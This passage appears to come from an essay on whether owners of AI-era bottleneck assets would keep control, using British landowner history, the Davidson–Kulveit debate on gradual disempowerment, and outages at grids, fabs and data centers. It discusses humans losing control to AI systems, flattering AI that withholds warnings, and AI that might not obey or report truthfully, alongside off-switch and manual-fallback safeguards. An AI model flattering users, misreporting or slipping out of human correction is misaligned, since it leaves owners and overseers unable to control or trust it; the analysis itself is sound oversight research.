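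Landowners fared worse than Britain's did in Russia, where a revolution took their estates outright. The British timetable may also be a poor guide to an AI-run economy, because Britain's economy doubled only three or four times between 1780 and 1914. An economy that doubled every year would grow that much within four years. If growth erodes the owners' position, they would have very little time, but if they lose it mainly through taxes and elections, as British landowners did, they might keep it much longer.

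### Farmland and coal

The comparison with landowners is also weak because the owners of chip factories and power plants hold what the new economy needs. Landowners held farmland, which the old economy had depended on, and by the 1870s Britain could import cheap American grain instead. A better comparison would be with landowners who happened to own something industry required.

Many peers developed coal mines, docks and railways on their estates, and some owned land where cities were growing. The Grosvenor family's nearly worthless fields in west London became Mayfair and Pimlico. By 1874 the head of the family, the Duke of Westminster, was probably the richest man in Britain, and in the late 1990s his successor still was, with an estimated £4 billion. The right land could therefore keep a family rich for more than a century, but it didn't give the dukes any way to stop London's economy.

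Coal is an even closer comparison, because Britain's factories and railways ran on it. Landowners often owned the coal under their estates, and for generations they charged mining companies a royalty on every ton. In 1938 Parliament passed a law that transferred all unmined coal to the state and paid the owners about £66 million. The miners, not the landowners, had the power to cut off the supply. In 1912 almost a million miners went on strike and won a minimum-wage law within about five weeks. An AI-run economy would have no miners, so that kind of leverage would belong to whoever could stop the machines.

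A footnote in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* lists what peers would have to own to dominate Britain again, including prime urban land, core minerals, communications infrastructure and innovative companies. Bottleneck owners already hold assets of this kind, so they start in a better position than most landowners did in 1780. This protects them from the threat Millidge sees in new kinds of capital, at least until something else becomes the bottleneck, but it doesn't protect them from managers who know more than they do.

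### Would the people at the top lose power too?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, doubts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that everyone would lose control. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence once nobody needs their work, but expects a small group to end up with the power if AI systems do as they are told.

The essay's economic argument is that all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and that AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from ever more copies might push their pay down to the cost of their computing, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax the wages. Low pay and taxes would keep Millidge's leak small. One reader objected that companies face competition too, yet some still earn more than their costs and grow.

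The political argument starts from the premise that only a few countries and companies lead in AI. For all people to lose control, the few dozen who run them would have to lose it too, despite having AI advisers to warn them. These leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, and people who do that often learn to cooperate. Davidson guesses that people losing all power while AI does as it is told is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

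Davidson also sets out the best case against this view. There might be 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, so hundreds of people would have to agree. Each side's AI would need to inspect the other's before trusting it, and neither side would allow that. Companies might also find that flattering AI sells better than truthful AI, in which case nobody would get the warnings. Davidson found this case more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

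Jan Kulveit, *Gradual Disempowerment*'s lead author, replied beneath the essay that people can keep formal power while losing real power. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects customs duties in the king's name. Centuries ago the king had a large say in those duties and could spend the money, but now he has neither power.

Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, not the person at its head. If they served the American state in general, officials would end up approving decisions they had no real part in. If they served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another reader pointed out that English kings did not lose their power quietly; Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded.

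Each side may be right about different owners. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, could order changes to an AI manager that had stopped serving him, which fits Davidson's argument. ASML has no controlling shareholder. An AI system that served ASML "as a company" would be serving an institution, much as Kulveit describes, and nobody would have both the reason and the votes to correct it. So ASML, the firm with the strongest chokepoint, may also be one where people could lose control without anyone noticing.

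Small investors are in a weaker position than either. A commenter on the essay noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have since sold shares to the public, but only after private investors had gained from years of growth. Those shares also give their holders very little control.

### From the store to headquarters

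Control can move inside a company without any change in who owns it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, explain why AI tends to move decisions from local managers to headquarters. They start with the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy because the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot. A café manager, for example, knows things about the neighborhood's tastes that headquarters doesn't. AI weakens this argument because it can record much of what local managers know and process far more of it at once than the people at headquarters could.

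Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn this into a condition. A company has N similar sites, and headquarters can keep track of K of them. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. Without headquarters, the manager could still get a fraction α of that effort's uncoordinated value. Central ownership is sure to be more efficient if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

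With ten sites and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort about 2.5 times as valuable if headquarters can follow only five of the sites, but only 1.24 times as valuable if AI lets it follow all ten.

Companies were using technology to direct stores from headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

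Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local because people may still handle rare situations better than AI, some machines must react faster than a signal can travel to headquarters and back, and laws may require a human to decide. But they think these cases will become a smaller part of the economy.

Centralization would at first make refusal easier for the owner of a chain of power plants. Fifty plant managers might argue with an order to shut down, or warn the government, whereas a central system could carry it out at once. But the owner would depend on that system to obey and to report truthfully what the plants were doing. The plant managers, like the cookie store managers, would have little practice at planning after years of following the system's plan.

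### Could the staff run it by hand?

Software already makes most of the routine decisions on a power grid. Every five minutes, software at the grid operator PJM works out which plants should run, and it sends some of them new instructions every two seconds. Most grid software follows rules and calculations that engineers wrote, so it is not AI in the modern sense, but its failures show how much people rely on it. In August 2003 an alarm system failed at an Ohio utility, and for more than an hour the operators didn't realize they were losing track of their grid. The blackout that followed cut off power to about 50 million people.

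People can still run parts of a grid without the software. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

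A modern chip factory can't fall back on manual operation. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several months, and software decides which machine it visits next and how that machine processes it. In August 2018, a computer virus spread through TSMC's factories. Engineers couldn't run the infected machines by hand, so production on them stopped for up to three days until the software worked again. TSMC expected to lose about 3 percent of its revenue for the quarter.

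Data centers fall in between. In 2018 Google began letting an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centers, but staff could switch back to ordinary automatic controls at any time. But nobody could assign work to thousands of chips by hand. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected all of Facebook's data centers from one another and from the internet. The failure also disabled the tools engineers would have used to fix it remotely, so they had to go to the buildings, where security systems slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours.

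All these sites are much easier to switch off than to run. Staff at a fab or data center can cut the power even if they understand little of what the machines are doing. An owner's ability to refuse could outlast the staff's ability to operate the plant by many years, provided people can reach a switch that works without the AI. If AI systems also controlled the doors and the repair robots, the owner would need a mechanical switch outside the AI systems' network and people who were allowed to reach it.

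Restarting a site without the AI is harder than shutting it down, and staff need practice to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle emergencies while depriving them of the routine work that would prepare them. An owner could test whether the staff can run the site by disconnecting the AI for a day each year. If they couldn't, the owner could still shut the site down but would need the AI's help to start it again. A brief shutdown would then be a risky way to win ordinary concessions, since the owner could not be sure of ending it.
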